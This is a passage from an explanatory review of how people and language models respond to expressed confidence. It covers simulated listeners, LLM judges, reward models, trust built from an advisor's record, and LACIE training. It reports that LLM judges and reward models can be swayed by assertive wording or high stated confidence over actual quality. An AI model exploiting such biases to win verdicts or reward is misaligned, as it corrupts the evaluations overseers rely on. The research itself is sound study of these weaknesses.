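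That explanation doesn't fit the larger models as well. Under the rules of the game, a listener that takes "I'm certain it's" to mean a probability well above one half should rely on the answer, yet Qwen 72B assigned an average probability of only 35 per cent to relying on it. Nobody has tested the same model on both tasks with the same phrases, but together the results suggest that a model can interpret a confidence marker as the speaker means it and still not act on it as a person would.

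### When the listener knows the answer

Belem and colleagues then used statements that people and models could check against their own knowledge, half of them true and half false. They still asked what the speaker believed, so whether the statement was true should have made no difference. For example, a speaker who says it is likely that the capital of Peru is Lima expresses the same confidence as one who says it is likely that the capital is Quito.

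What people knew distracted them only slightly. Their average agreement score fell by 0.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the models. The six models that matched people best gave the same expression a number 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap varied by word and reached 49.5 points for "possible". On 400 more statements drawn from school science questions, nine of the ten models still gave higher numbers to true statements, by 6 to 17 points.

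The same thing happened in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two fictional studies, each with a "probable" finding. ChatGPT used "conclude" in the headline for the study blaming human activity for climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" in the headline for the study linking vaccines to autism.

Listeners can reasonably use their own knowledge when deciding whether to accept an answer, but not when reporting what a speaker believes. Someone who knows that the capital of Peru is Lima should reject Quito however confidently a speaker says it. But a simulated listener that knows more than the person it represents will resist wrong answers stated confidently that would fool that person, and accept correct answers stated hesitantly that the person would doubt. Both errors make confidence look less persuasive than it is.

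The trivia game hides the answer, which removes the most direct way for this knowledge to affect the model's response. A model might still estimate from the question how likely an agent was to get it right, which could be why Qwen 72B relied on strong markers in algebra but hardly ever in law. Wang and Hu could not check this because they had no answer key.

### Judges that penalise doubt

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to mark answers or to pick the better of two. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether expressions of confidence or doubt affect these judgments. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made three versions of each: a plain one, one with a phrase of certainty and one with a phrase of doubt. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and one version, and had to mark that version right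 or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer, so the added phrase should not have affected the result.

The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Certainty added | Plain | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
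| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4-turbo, marked down answers that expressed doubt. GPT-4o was far more affected than GPT-4-turbo, although it was the newer model. Most of the judges also accepted slightly fewer answers with added certainty than plain ones. One of the doubtful versions opened with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" before giving an answer. A judge might misclassify a phrase like that as a refusal, so some of the penalty might come from that error rather than from the expressed doubt.

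Human judges did not show the same bias. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the items to nine people, with three people marking each version. They were 87.3 per cent accurate on both the plain answers and those expressing certainty, and 87.0 per cent accurate on those expressing doubt. A sample this small could hide an effect of a few points, but not one as large as Llama 3 8B's.

Lee and colleagues' participants behaved very differently from the trivia game players, who relied on fewer than one in ten answers with weak markers. Both studies took their phrases from the same earlier collection, but Lee and colleagues' participants had the correct answer in front of them, while the players could see only the marker. So a judge that rejects answers expressed with doubt poorly imitates people who know the correct answer, but it may be closer to people who have only the marker to go on.

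The penalty for expressing doubt can change which model wins a comparison. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models 58.6 per cent of the time when their outputs had no markers of confidence or doubt. This fell to 22.8 per cent when Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's outputs without changing the content.

### Are newer judges harder to sway?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which includes a test of assertive wording. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A model then rewrote each pair so that the worse answer sounded assertive and the better one did not. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

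Assertive wording overturned 5.9 per cent of correct verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3 per cent for o4-mini, 23.3 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 35.3 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rate was higher still, at 68.4 per cent, for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to judge.

The benchmark measures how often models depart from the original human ranking, but people never ranked the rewritten pairs, and some might have changed their minds too. The researchers also discarded any pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the original ranking after the rewriting. This removed pairs whose quality had changed, but probably also some of the most persuasive rewrites, so the measured rates may be too low.

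How much assertiveness sways a model judge depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and compared three ways of prompting the judge. The change shifted the probability of a favourable verdict by at most 2 points under the most resistant prompt and by 8 to 14 points under the most susceptible one.

Results from 2024 judges may not apply to the current generation. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the once common bias towards answers in a particular position had almost disappeared from 2026 judges. Appeals to authority and emotional tone still influenced them, and all five showed a bias related to length. None of these cues is the same as expressed confidence, but an appeal to authority is similar enough that it would be unwise to assume expressed confidence no longer biases judges.

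### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A reward model scores answers during training, and the speaker learns to produce answers that score well. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how confidence stated as a number affects the scores these models give. They took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from a standard test set and attached a random confidence score to each answer. High confidence scores were between 7 and 10, and low ones between 0 and 3.

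When two answers were identical except for their confidence scores, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. This shows only that a preference exists, since even a slight one would decide between otherwise identical answers. But the preference was also strong enough to outweigh real differences in quality, because when the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without any scores.

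Reward models' bias toward confident answers may come from their training data, because they learn from human preferences and people also tend to prefer confident advisors. But Leng and colleagues noted that these data rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The bias runs in the same direction as people's, but we don't know whether it is as large, because the study did not ask people to judge the altered answers.

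Their remedy was to train the reward model further on the same answers with high and low scores attached. It minimises this quantity, where R is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

−log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high))

Each term is small when the reward model gives the appropriate confidence score a higher reward than the inappropriate one, and large when it does not. If a good answer gets 2 points more with high confidence than with low, the first term is about 0.13. If it gets 2 points less, the term is about 2.13. The model therefore learns to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

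Leng and colleagues used both versions of the reward model to train Llama 3 8B, with prompts that asked it to state its confidence. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama trained with the ordinary reward model had a calibration error of 0.22. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the corrected reward model, the calibration error fell to 0.12 and the AUROC rose to 0.56, while accuracy stayed almost the same. The correction made the reward follow answer quality more closely, but it did not make the reward model respond more like a person. It may have done the reverse, since people often reward advisors' unjustified confidence.

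### Too little in one task, too much in another

One model can respond too little to confidence in one task and too much in another. Both the trivia game and JudgeBiasBench tested Qwen2.5 7B. In the game, replacing a weak marker with a strong one raised its reliance by about 11 points, compared with 77 for people. On the benchmark, assertive wording overturned almost a quarter of its correct verdicts. The two percentages measure different things, but the second shows that the model isn't simply insensitive to tone.

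The difference may come from the choices each task offers. In the trivia game, a model can always look the answer up, and most of these models did so even when the agent sounded certain. A judge comparing two answers has to pick one, so if it can barely tell which is better, a small preference for assertive wording will decide its choice. Qwen2.5 7B picked the better answer in only 70 per cent of the original pairs, compared with 87 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it probably had trouble telling which answer was better in many more pairs.

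The errors therefore depend on the listener's task. Models deciding whether to rely on a hidden answer mostly give certainty too little weight, and some also give the subject too much. Models marking answers against a key often give doubt too much weight compared with people doing the same job, who give it almost none. Reward models favour high stated confidence, as people often do, but we would need human ratings of the same answers to tell whether they favour it too much. Making a model generally more or less trusting would not fix all of these errors. For example, an adjustment that made Qwen 72B accept confident answers more often in the trivia game would not stop GPT-4o from rejecting correct answers that begin with an expression of doubt.

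## What does an advisor's record change?

People usually take less advice from an advisor who has often been wrong, and an advisor loses more credibility for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. But people can only make these adjustments if they find out about the mistakes. In one set of experiments, participants who never learned the right answers followed an always-wrong chatbot about as often as an always-right one. Language models can also adjust to a source's record when they have one, although not always as people do. The listeners in *LACIE* and in Wang and Hu's version of the trivia game had no such record.

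### How people form a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisors quickly but revised them unevenly, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

A listener can reasonably react more strongly to an advisor's mistake than to a right answer. Suppose good advisors are right 95 per cent of the time and poor ones 60 per cent, and a listener thinks a new advisor is equally likely to be either. A right answer is only 1.6 times as likely from a good advisor as from a poor one, so it raises the probability that the advisor is good from 50 to 61 per cent. A wrong answer is eight times as likely from a poor advisor, so it lowers the probability from 50 to 11 per cent. The advisor would need five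 right answers to make up for one mistake. People may react to mistakes even more strongly than this, but showing that they react more to mistakes than to right answers isn't enough to establish it.

An advisor's confidence also affects how much credibility they lose when they make a mistake. In two experiments, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that witnesses lost more credibility for errors they had been confident about. The Psychologist describes the case of two witnesses to a car accident. People first found the confident witness more credible, as the confidence heuristic predicts. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible. These errors had no direct bearing on the accident, but they showed how well each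 witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from experiments in which participants chose between two opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. People seem to rely on a source's confidence until they learn how well it matches the source's accuracy, and then they rely on that match instead.

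People tend to distrust confident but unreliable sources, at least when they receive feedback or can easily get it (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, cited in Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*). When checking is difficult, a confident source may therefore keep an undeserved advantage.

### Judging an advisor without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that when people aren't told the right answers, they judge an advisor by whether the advisor agrees with them, and give more weight to the cases where they are confident in their own answer. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that an advisor who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is unsure learns much less about the advisor from a disagreement.

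A formula for questions with two options shows why this can work. If the listener is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a listener is right 70 per cent of the time. An advisor with 80 per cent accuracy will agree with this listener 62 per cent of the time, and one with 60 per cent accuracy will agree 54 per cent of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. On questions where the listener is right 95 per cent of the time, the two advisors agree with the listener 77 and 59 per cent of the time, a difference of 18 points. On questions where the listener is right only 55 per cent of the time, the difference is 2 points. Listeners who can tell which of their own answers are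 reliable will therefore learn an advisor's accuracy faster by paying most attention to agreement on those answers.

In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71 per cent of the time. After answering, the volunteer heard one of four recorded advisors say either "I'm sure it was on the left" or "I think it was on the left" (or right), and then gave a final answer. The advisors differed in accuracy and calibration. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback. Both groups came to value accurate advisors and well-calibrated ones.

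The method fails when the advisor and the listener make the same mistakes. If a listener is right 70 per cent of the time, an advisor who makes exactly the same mistakes will always agree with them, whereas an independent advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree only 62 per cent of the time. The listener will therefore trust the worse advisor more. Weighting by confidence doesn't help if the listener is also confident about the shared mistakes, because agreement on them then counts strongly in the advisor's favour. When Pescetelli and Yeung made the errors of participants and advisors overlap in later experiments, trust formed without feedback differed from trust formed with feedback in the way this reasoning predicts.

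### Trust in an AI after confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track people's trust in a simulated AI over 60 questions. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each question, the AI gave an answer and a confidence percentage. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the truth.

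The AI was normally right 70 per cent of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. But on questions 11 to 15, some participants saw five wrong answers, each given with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, while others saw five right answers, each given with only 10 to 40 per cent confidence. The AI then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

Participants who saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers. They also became worse at judging when the AI was right, making correct decisions 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent in the other group. The hesitant right answers reduced bets less but lowered later earnings nearly as much. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after those answers and 4.0 cents after the confident errors, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither.

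Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Mean bet up to question 40 | Mean bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after one error could have been chance, but three errors clearly lowered bets, which fell no further once there were more than five. The AI's cumulative accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to 47 per cent after five errors and climbed back to about 61 per cent by question 40, but the participants' bets hardly recovered. Participants may have suspected that a system that had failed several times in a row would do so again, which is a sensible worry, although in this game it cost them money.

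The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the AI's confidence, because five confident errors differ from five hesitant right answers in both accuracy and confidence. Separating the two effects would require a group that saw the AI make five hesitant errors in a row, which would make it comparable to the unconfident witness in the car accident study.

### When people never learn the right answer

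Participants in the betting game always found out whether the AI had been right, but people who read a chatbot's answers often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this matters. Their participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science and probability. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

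The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
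|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, participants mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another person, participants mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

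The third experiment, the most demanding test, randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to conditions, some of which replaced the conversation with a one-line hint. On the final question, the advisor argued for the wrong answer. This was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. After four helpful conversations with feedback, two-thirds of the students gave up their right answer. Without feedback, students followed the unhelpful advisor 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent of the time. That gap could easily be chance, so the advisor's record made no detectable difference there.

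People sometimes followed an advisor even when they knew it had a bad record. In the first experiment, where participants were unsure of their final answer, 61 per cent followed an advisor after learning that it had been wrong four times out of four. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. A simulated listener that reproduced these ratings would therefore greatly underestimate how often people follow such advice.

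In the second experiment, participants without feedback still judged that the helpful advisor had said fewer incorrect things than the unhelpful one. In their first conversation, when they had no record to judge by, false arguments also persuaded them less often than true ones (54 per cent compared with 88). But resisting one false argument didn't make them more suspicious of the advisor's next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

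This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which people learned about advisors without feedback. The form of the advice may partly explain the conflict. Yaniv and Kleinberger's advisors gave a date and a range, so they could reveal their ignorance with a very wide range or an absurd date, such as 1450 for the US Constitution. An advisor who chooses between two options reveals less, and a fluent chatbot can explain away an implausible answer.

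Jones and colleagues also made agreement useless as evidence. Participants were wrong on half of the questions used in the first four conversations, and every advisor agreed with them half the time, however accurate it was. Since participants had been confident about all four answers, the method that Pescetelli and Yeung describe would not have helped them judge the advisors. People's confident answers to everyday questions are probably right more than half the time, so agreement should help them somewhat. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people can learn without feedback. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and all five conversations took place in one session.

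The fourth experiment suggests that people start out trusting chatbots and that experience mostly lowers that trust. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human advisors. After four right answers its rate rose only to 90 per cent, an increase that could be chance, and after a mixed record it fell to 55 per cent. But the comparison with the first conversation is unfair, because the advisor was right more often then than in the last one. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, the rate rose from 74 to 90 per cent after a helpful record, so trust in a chatbot can grow, although it starts too high to grow much.

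A good record barely helped the human advisors, perhaps because they explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. If poor explanations are the reason, the effect of a record on whether people take advice depends partly on how well the advisor explains the next answer. A simulated listener given only a tally of right and wrong answers would miss this.

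### Models that remember their partners

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, counted how often models pay to check a partner's work as a measure of how their trust in it develops. Four agents play a series of games in which they must assemble a password from four puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to only one puzzle and can spend a coin to check another. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. The model being tested runs three of the agents, and a script controls the fourth. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

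The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the last column, the scripted teammate gave a wrong answer in the first game and right answers in the next ten.

| Model | No memory | Memory, reliable teammate | Memory, one early error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
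| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked far less when they had a record of their teammates being reliable. One early error cancelled this effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced it for Opus and GPT-5.1, and didn't change how much Sonnet checked on average. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had made the error, while Opus and Sonnet didn't single it out.

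The timing of errors mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two errors in a row, but only 24 per cent after two errors far apart. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story about each teammate from game to game, and that adjacent errors fit a story of unreliability better than scattered ones.

Chen compares the models' slow recovery of trust to the way people give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But no people played the game, and each condition with errors had only ten runs per model. The results show that a model with a memory can form something like a reputation, but they don't show that it does so as quickly or slowly as people do.

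Models are better at identifying the best source from a record than at benefiting from that knowledge. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90 per cent of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, small Qwen models did so only 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that agents learned to judge accurately how far to trust their partners over repeated negotiations, but without guidance this did not significantly improve their results. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that remembering peers changed which ones agents consulted but did not make the agents detectably more accurate. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people also often followed an advisor they knew was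 unreliable.

### Why the best response isn't the human one

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether seven models could turn evidence about a partner into good decisions. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. Because the prompt states how the partner behaves and what everything costs, Chu and Huang could add each choice's immediate expected cost to the expected cost of the best decisions that could follow. The best choice has the lowest total.

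GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5 per cent (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and all six bought unnecessary checks. In the 32 scenarios where it was best to start without a check, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one of these scenarios, a check cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only about 0.05. More than half of all the unnecessary checks could not have improved a later decision, whatever their result.

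A model can react to evidence in the right direction and still not make the best choice. In another test, Chu and Huang gave the models pairs of histories that differed in how the partner had behaved. Sonnet changed its choice exactly when it should have, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86 per cent of the pairs. For example, it chose a contract with more protection than necessary after a partner succeeded, and an even safer one after a failure.

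These scores measure how well the models decide, not how closely they resemble people, and Chu and Huang tested no human participants. Good decisions can differ from human ones. On a question with two options, an advisor that has always been wrong is as informative as one that has always been right if the pattern continues, because the listener can choose the opposite answer. An optimal listener that expected this would never follow such an advisor, but 61 per cent of the unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment followed one. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be a poor stand-in for a human reader because it uses evidence so well. The other models' mistakes aren't evidence that they are more like people, since nobody has shown that people would buy the same unnecessary checks.

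### Labels in place of a record

A listener with no record of a speaker can use a description of the source instead. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* tested four models on yes-or-no questions after telling them how friends, experts or other language models had supposedly answered. These answers were right half the time, so following them could not improve accuracy on average.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, when nine experts unanimously gave the wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the tested models gave the same answer 36.5 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer came from nine language models, the tested models gave it 16 per cent of the time, not much more than the 10 to 12 per cent of such questions they got wrong without advice. Friends had about as little influence as language models. A second experiment set one human expert against one language model. The tested models seldom changed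 their answers, but when they did, they sided with the expert 81 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the type of question.

Descriptions of an advisor may affect models more strongly than people. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked five models and a group of people to make decisions about fictional characters. When the character was a senior manager, describing them as high rather than low in competence raised trust-related ratings by 3.6 points for the models and 1.6 for people. The effects of kindness and integrity were also more than twice as large for the models. In the trivia game, by contrast, the larger models reacted less than half as strongly as people to confidence markers. If both patterns hold for the same simulated listener, a developer who adds a few words about the speaker's expertise could easily mask the effect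 of the speaker's expressed confidence.

A label can also distort how a model uses an advisor's record. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, as people had in an earlier study. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One source had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the expert and the algorithm had the better record equally often. Most of the models favoured the algorithm in this test, and the smaller ones often bet on it even when the expert had the better record.

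This mismatch disappeared in newer models. When Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference in stated trust was close to zero. The newer models were much better at betting on the stronger source, and their remaining preference for betting on algorithms was just short of statistical significance. Bo and colleagues point out that this may make them less suitable for simulating people, who do have biases about algorithms. A developer who switches to a more capable model could therefore end up with a simulated listener that is less like human readers.

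### What history would a simulated listener need?

Dhuliawala and colleagues say a user's decision depends on the question, the AI's message and the user's mental model of the AI, which the user updates after each outcome. A simulated listener that reads each answer in isolation has no such model to update, so a reward computed from its judgments can't penalise the speaker for losing a reader's trust.

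To form a reputation, the listener would need to know which speaker gave each earlier answer, how confident it sounded and whether it turned out to be right. A simple version could keep a separate tally for each level of confidence. For confident answers, the estimate might be:

expected accuracy = (r₀ + r) / (r₀ + r + w₀ + kw)

Here r and w are the numbers of confident answers the listener has seen turn out right and wrong, r₀ and w₀ set its initial trust, and k is the weight it gives a wrong answer relative to a right one. Suppose r₀ is 9 and w₀ is 1, so the listener starts out expecting confident answers to be right 90 per cent of the time. After six right answers and four wrong ones, the estimate falls to 75 per cent if k is 1 and to 54 per cent if k is 3. Starting from 90 per cent, the speaker needs nine right answers to make up for one error if k is 1, and 27 if k is 3.

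Such a listener would lose trust faster than it regained it. Because it keeps separate tallies, a wrong answer given hesitantly would not reduce its trust in confident answers, which fits the experiments on witnesses. But none of the studies of people described here estimated k, and the tally ignores the order of errors, which affected the models in Chen's game. Developers would have to estimate k and the effect of order from data on people who saw a long series of answers from one speaker.

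The listener should also see only the outcomes that its human counterpart would learn. A developer with an answer key could put the result of every earlier answer into the listener's prompt, but the listener would then react to mistakes that most readers never discover. To represent readers without feedback, it would need their own answers and confidence, so that it could judge the speaker by how well the speaker's answers agree with theirs. It would also have to share their mistakes as well as their knowledge. If those readers behave like the participants whom Jones and colleagues left without feedback, the speaker's record will hardly affect whether they believe the speaker. A listener that reads each answer in isolation may then predict their behaviour better than one whose prompt includes every earlier error.

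## What happened when a simulated listener supplied the training reward?

Speakers trained against simulated listeners have helped people in some tests and misled them in others. The outcome seems to depend more on whether the reward also depended on what was true than on how humanlike the listener was. Few tests have involved people, and only one let them act on a speaker's advice and then see how their decision turned out.

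### How *LACIE* builds its training pairs

*LACIE* is the clearest example, although it dates from 2024 and the models it trained are now old. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset with an answer key, and had a Mistral 7B model answer each one ten times. They sampled the replies with some randomness, so one question could produce both right and wrong answers, each in confident and hesitant versions. They then used another prompt to extract the short answer from each reply and compared it with the key.

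The listener was another Mistral 7B model. It then read each reply with the answer removed and accepted or rejected it by its tone, using a cut-off of 0.66. The researchers ranked the four possible results.

| Answer | Listener's verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | Joint best |
| Wrong | Rejected | Joint best |
| Right | Rejected | Worse |
| Wrong | Accepted | Worst |

Each training pair consists of two differently ranked replies to the same question. The rarest of the five possible kinds of pair had 2,757 examples, so the researchers used that many of each kind, 13,785 in total. They trained the speaker on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

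In two-fifths of these pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the listener's verdict alone decides which reply is better. In another fifth, the listener rejected one right answer and one wrong one. The wrong answer ranks higher in these cases because rejecting it does no harm, whereas rejecting the right answer is a missed opportunity. Training can therefore push the speaker towards a wrong answer when the listener rejects a right one for a bad reason. This did not noticeably affect the Mistral speaker's accuracy on the questions it answered, which was 59 per cent before training and 60 per cent afterwards.

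### How the simulated listener scored the result

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained speakers of three sizes and tested them on 1,000 new questions, using the same Mistral listener throughout. For comparison, they also trained speakers on pairs that ranked right answers above wrong ones without using the listener. The table gives the results for the basic Mistral model. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepted.

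| Training | AUROC | Calibration error | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| *LACIE* | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |

Before training, the listener's probability of accepting a reply hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training on correctness alone changed this very little, so most of the rise in AUROC came from including the listener. The trained speaker also declined to answer a quarter of the questions, although its training examples included no abstentions. It chose these questions fairly well, since the untrained model had answered only 33 per cent of them correctly, compared with 62 per cent of the rest.

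All these scores come from the listener that supplied the training signal and helped to choose the best version of each speaker. They show that the speaker learned to communicate with that listener, whose standards could be strange. Before *LACIE* training, the listener accepted 98 per cent of the right answers from the chat version of Llama 3 70B but only 30 per cent of those from the base version. It was supposed to judge only the wording, so the difference probably comes from how the two versions worded their answers. No person judged the Llama answers, so we don't know whether people would have judged them the same way.

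A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out things people would notice. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained Mistral speaker answered "December", gave its confidence as 100 per cent and explained: "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Under the *LACIE* reward, this is an ideal reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want to work with a teammate who talks like this.

### The check with people

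To test whether the training helped people, the researchers chose 100 test questions, half of which the untrained Mistral model had answered correctly. Five annotators were told that the replies came from a teammate in a trivia game, and they accepted or rejected replies from the untrained and trained speakers. The researchers then removed the items whose answers the annotators knew, which left 79 replies from the untrained speaker and 78 from the trained one. The last row of the table is based on those totals.

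| Result | Untrained | *LACIE* |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained speaker as from the untrained one, and almost as many right ones. In the game's scoring, they gained a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong answer and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. They scored 6 points with the untrained speaker and 33.5 with the trained one. Rejecting every reply would have scored 23.5 with the untrained speaker and 22.5 with the trained one, so listening to the speaker lowered their score considerably before training and raised it afterwards.

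It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better expressions of confidence. If the trained speaker abstained as often as it did in the automatic test, about 20 of its 78 replies contained no answer to accept. Rejecting "I don't know" takes no skill, so these replies could account for all 14 of the additional correct rejections. The annotators also saw no replies from the speaker trained on correctness alone, so we can't tell from their verdicts how much the simulated listener added.

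### Recall fell for the listener but hardly for people

Training reduced recall, which reflects how well the speaker got right answers across, much more with the simulated listener than with human annotators. For the same Mistral model, recall fell from 0.76 to 0.55 with the simulated listener but only from 0.84 to 0.81 with people.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues attribute the fall in recall with the simulated listener to abstention. Abstention is unlikely to be the main reason, because the speaker trained on correctness alone abstained about a third as often and had even lower recall. Recall is also usually calculated only over the right answers a speaker gives, which leaves out abstentions.

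The simulated listener may instead have been less willing than people to accept hedged answers. By the usual definitions, the share of all replies that a listener accepts equals accuracy times recall divided by precision. The published averages imply that the simulated listener accepted about 75 per cent of replies before training and 36 per cent afterwards. People accepted 80 per cent before and 60 per cent afterwards. The two acceptance rates were roughly similar for the untrained speaker but differed much more once the speaker had learned to influence the simulated listener.

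Their instructions may explain why. The listener was instructed to reject any answer that didn't sound confident, while the annotators were to reject an answer only if they thought it less than 50 per cent likely to be right. The listener could therefore reject "I think it's December" when an annotator would accept it. The annotators could also see the answer and judge whether it was plausible, whereas the listener saw a blank in its place.

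The samples differed too. The researchers sorted replies into five bins by the listener's score and drew 20 from each, so the annotators may not have seen a typical mixture. The human check also included only 37 right answers from each speaker. By a rough calculation, the true change in human recall could be anywhere from a 20-point fall to a 15-point rise, and the simulated fall of 21 points is only just outside that range. The listener's verdicts on the same 157 replies would be a much better comparison.

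### What the human check could not test

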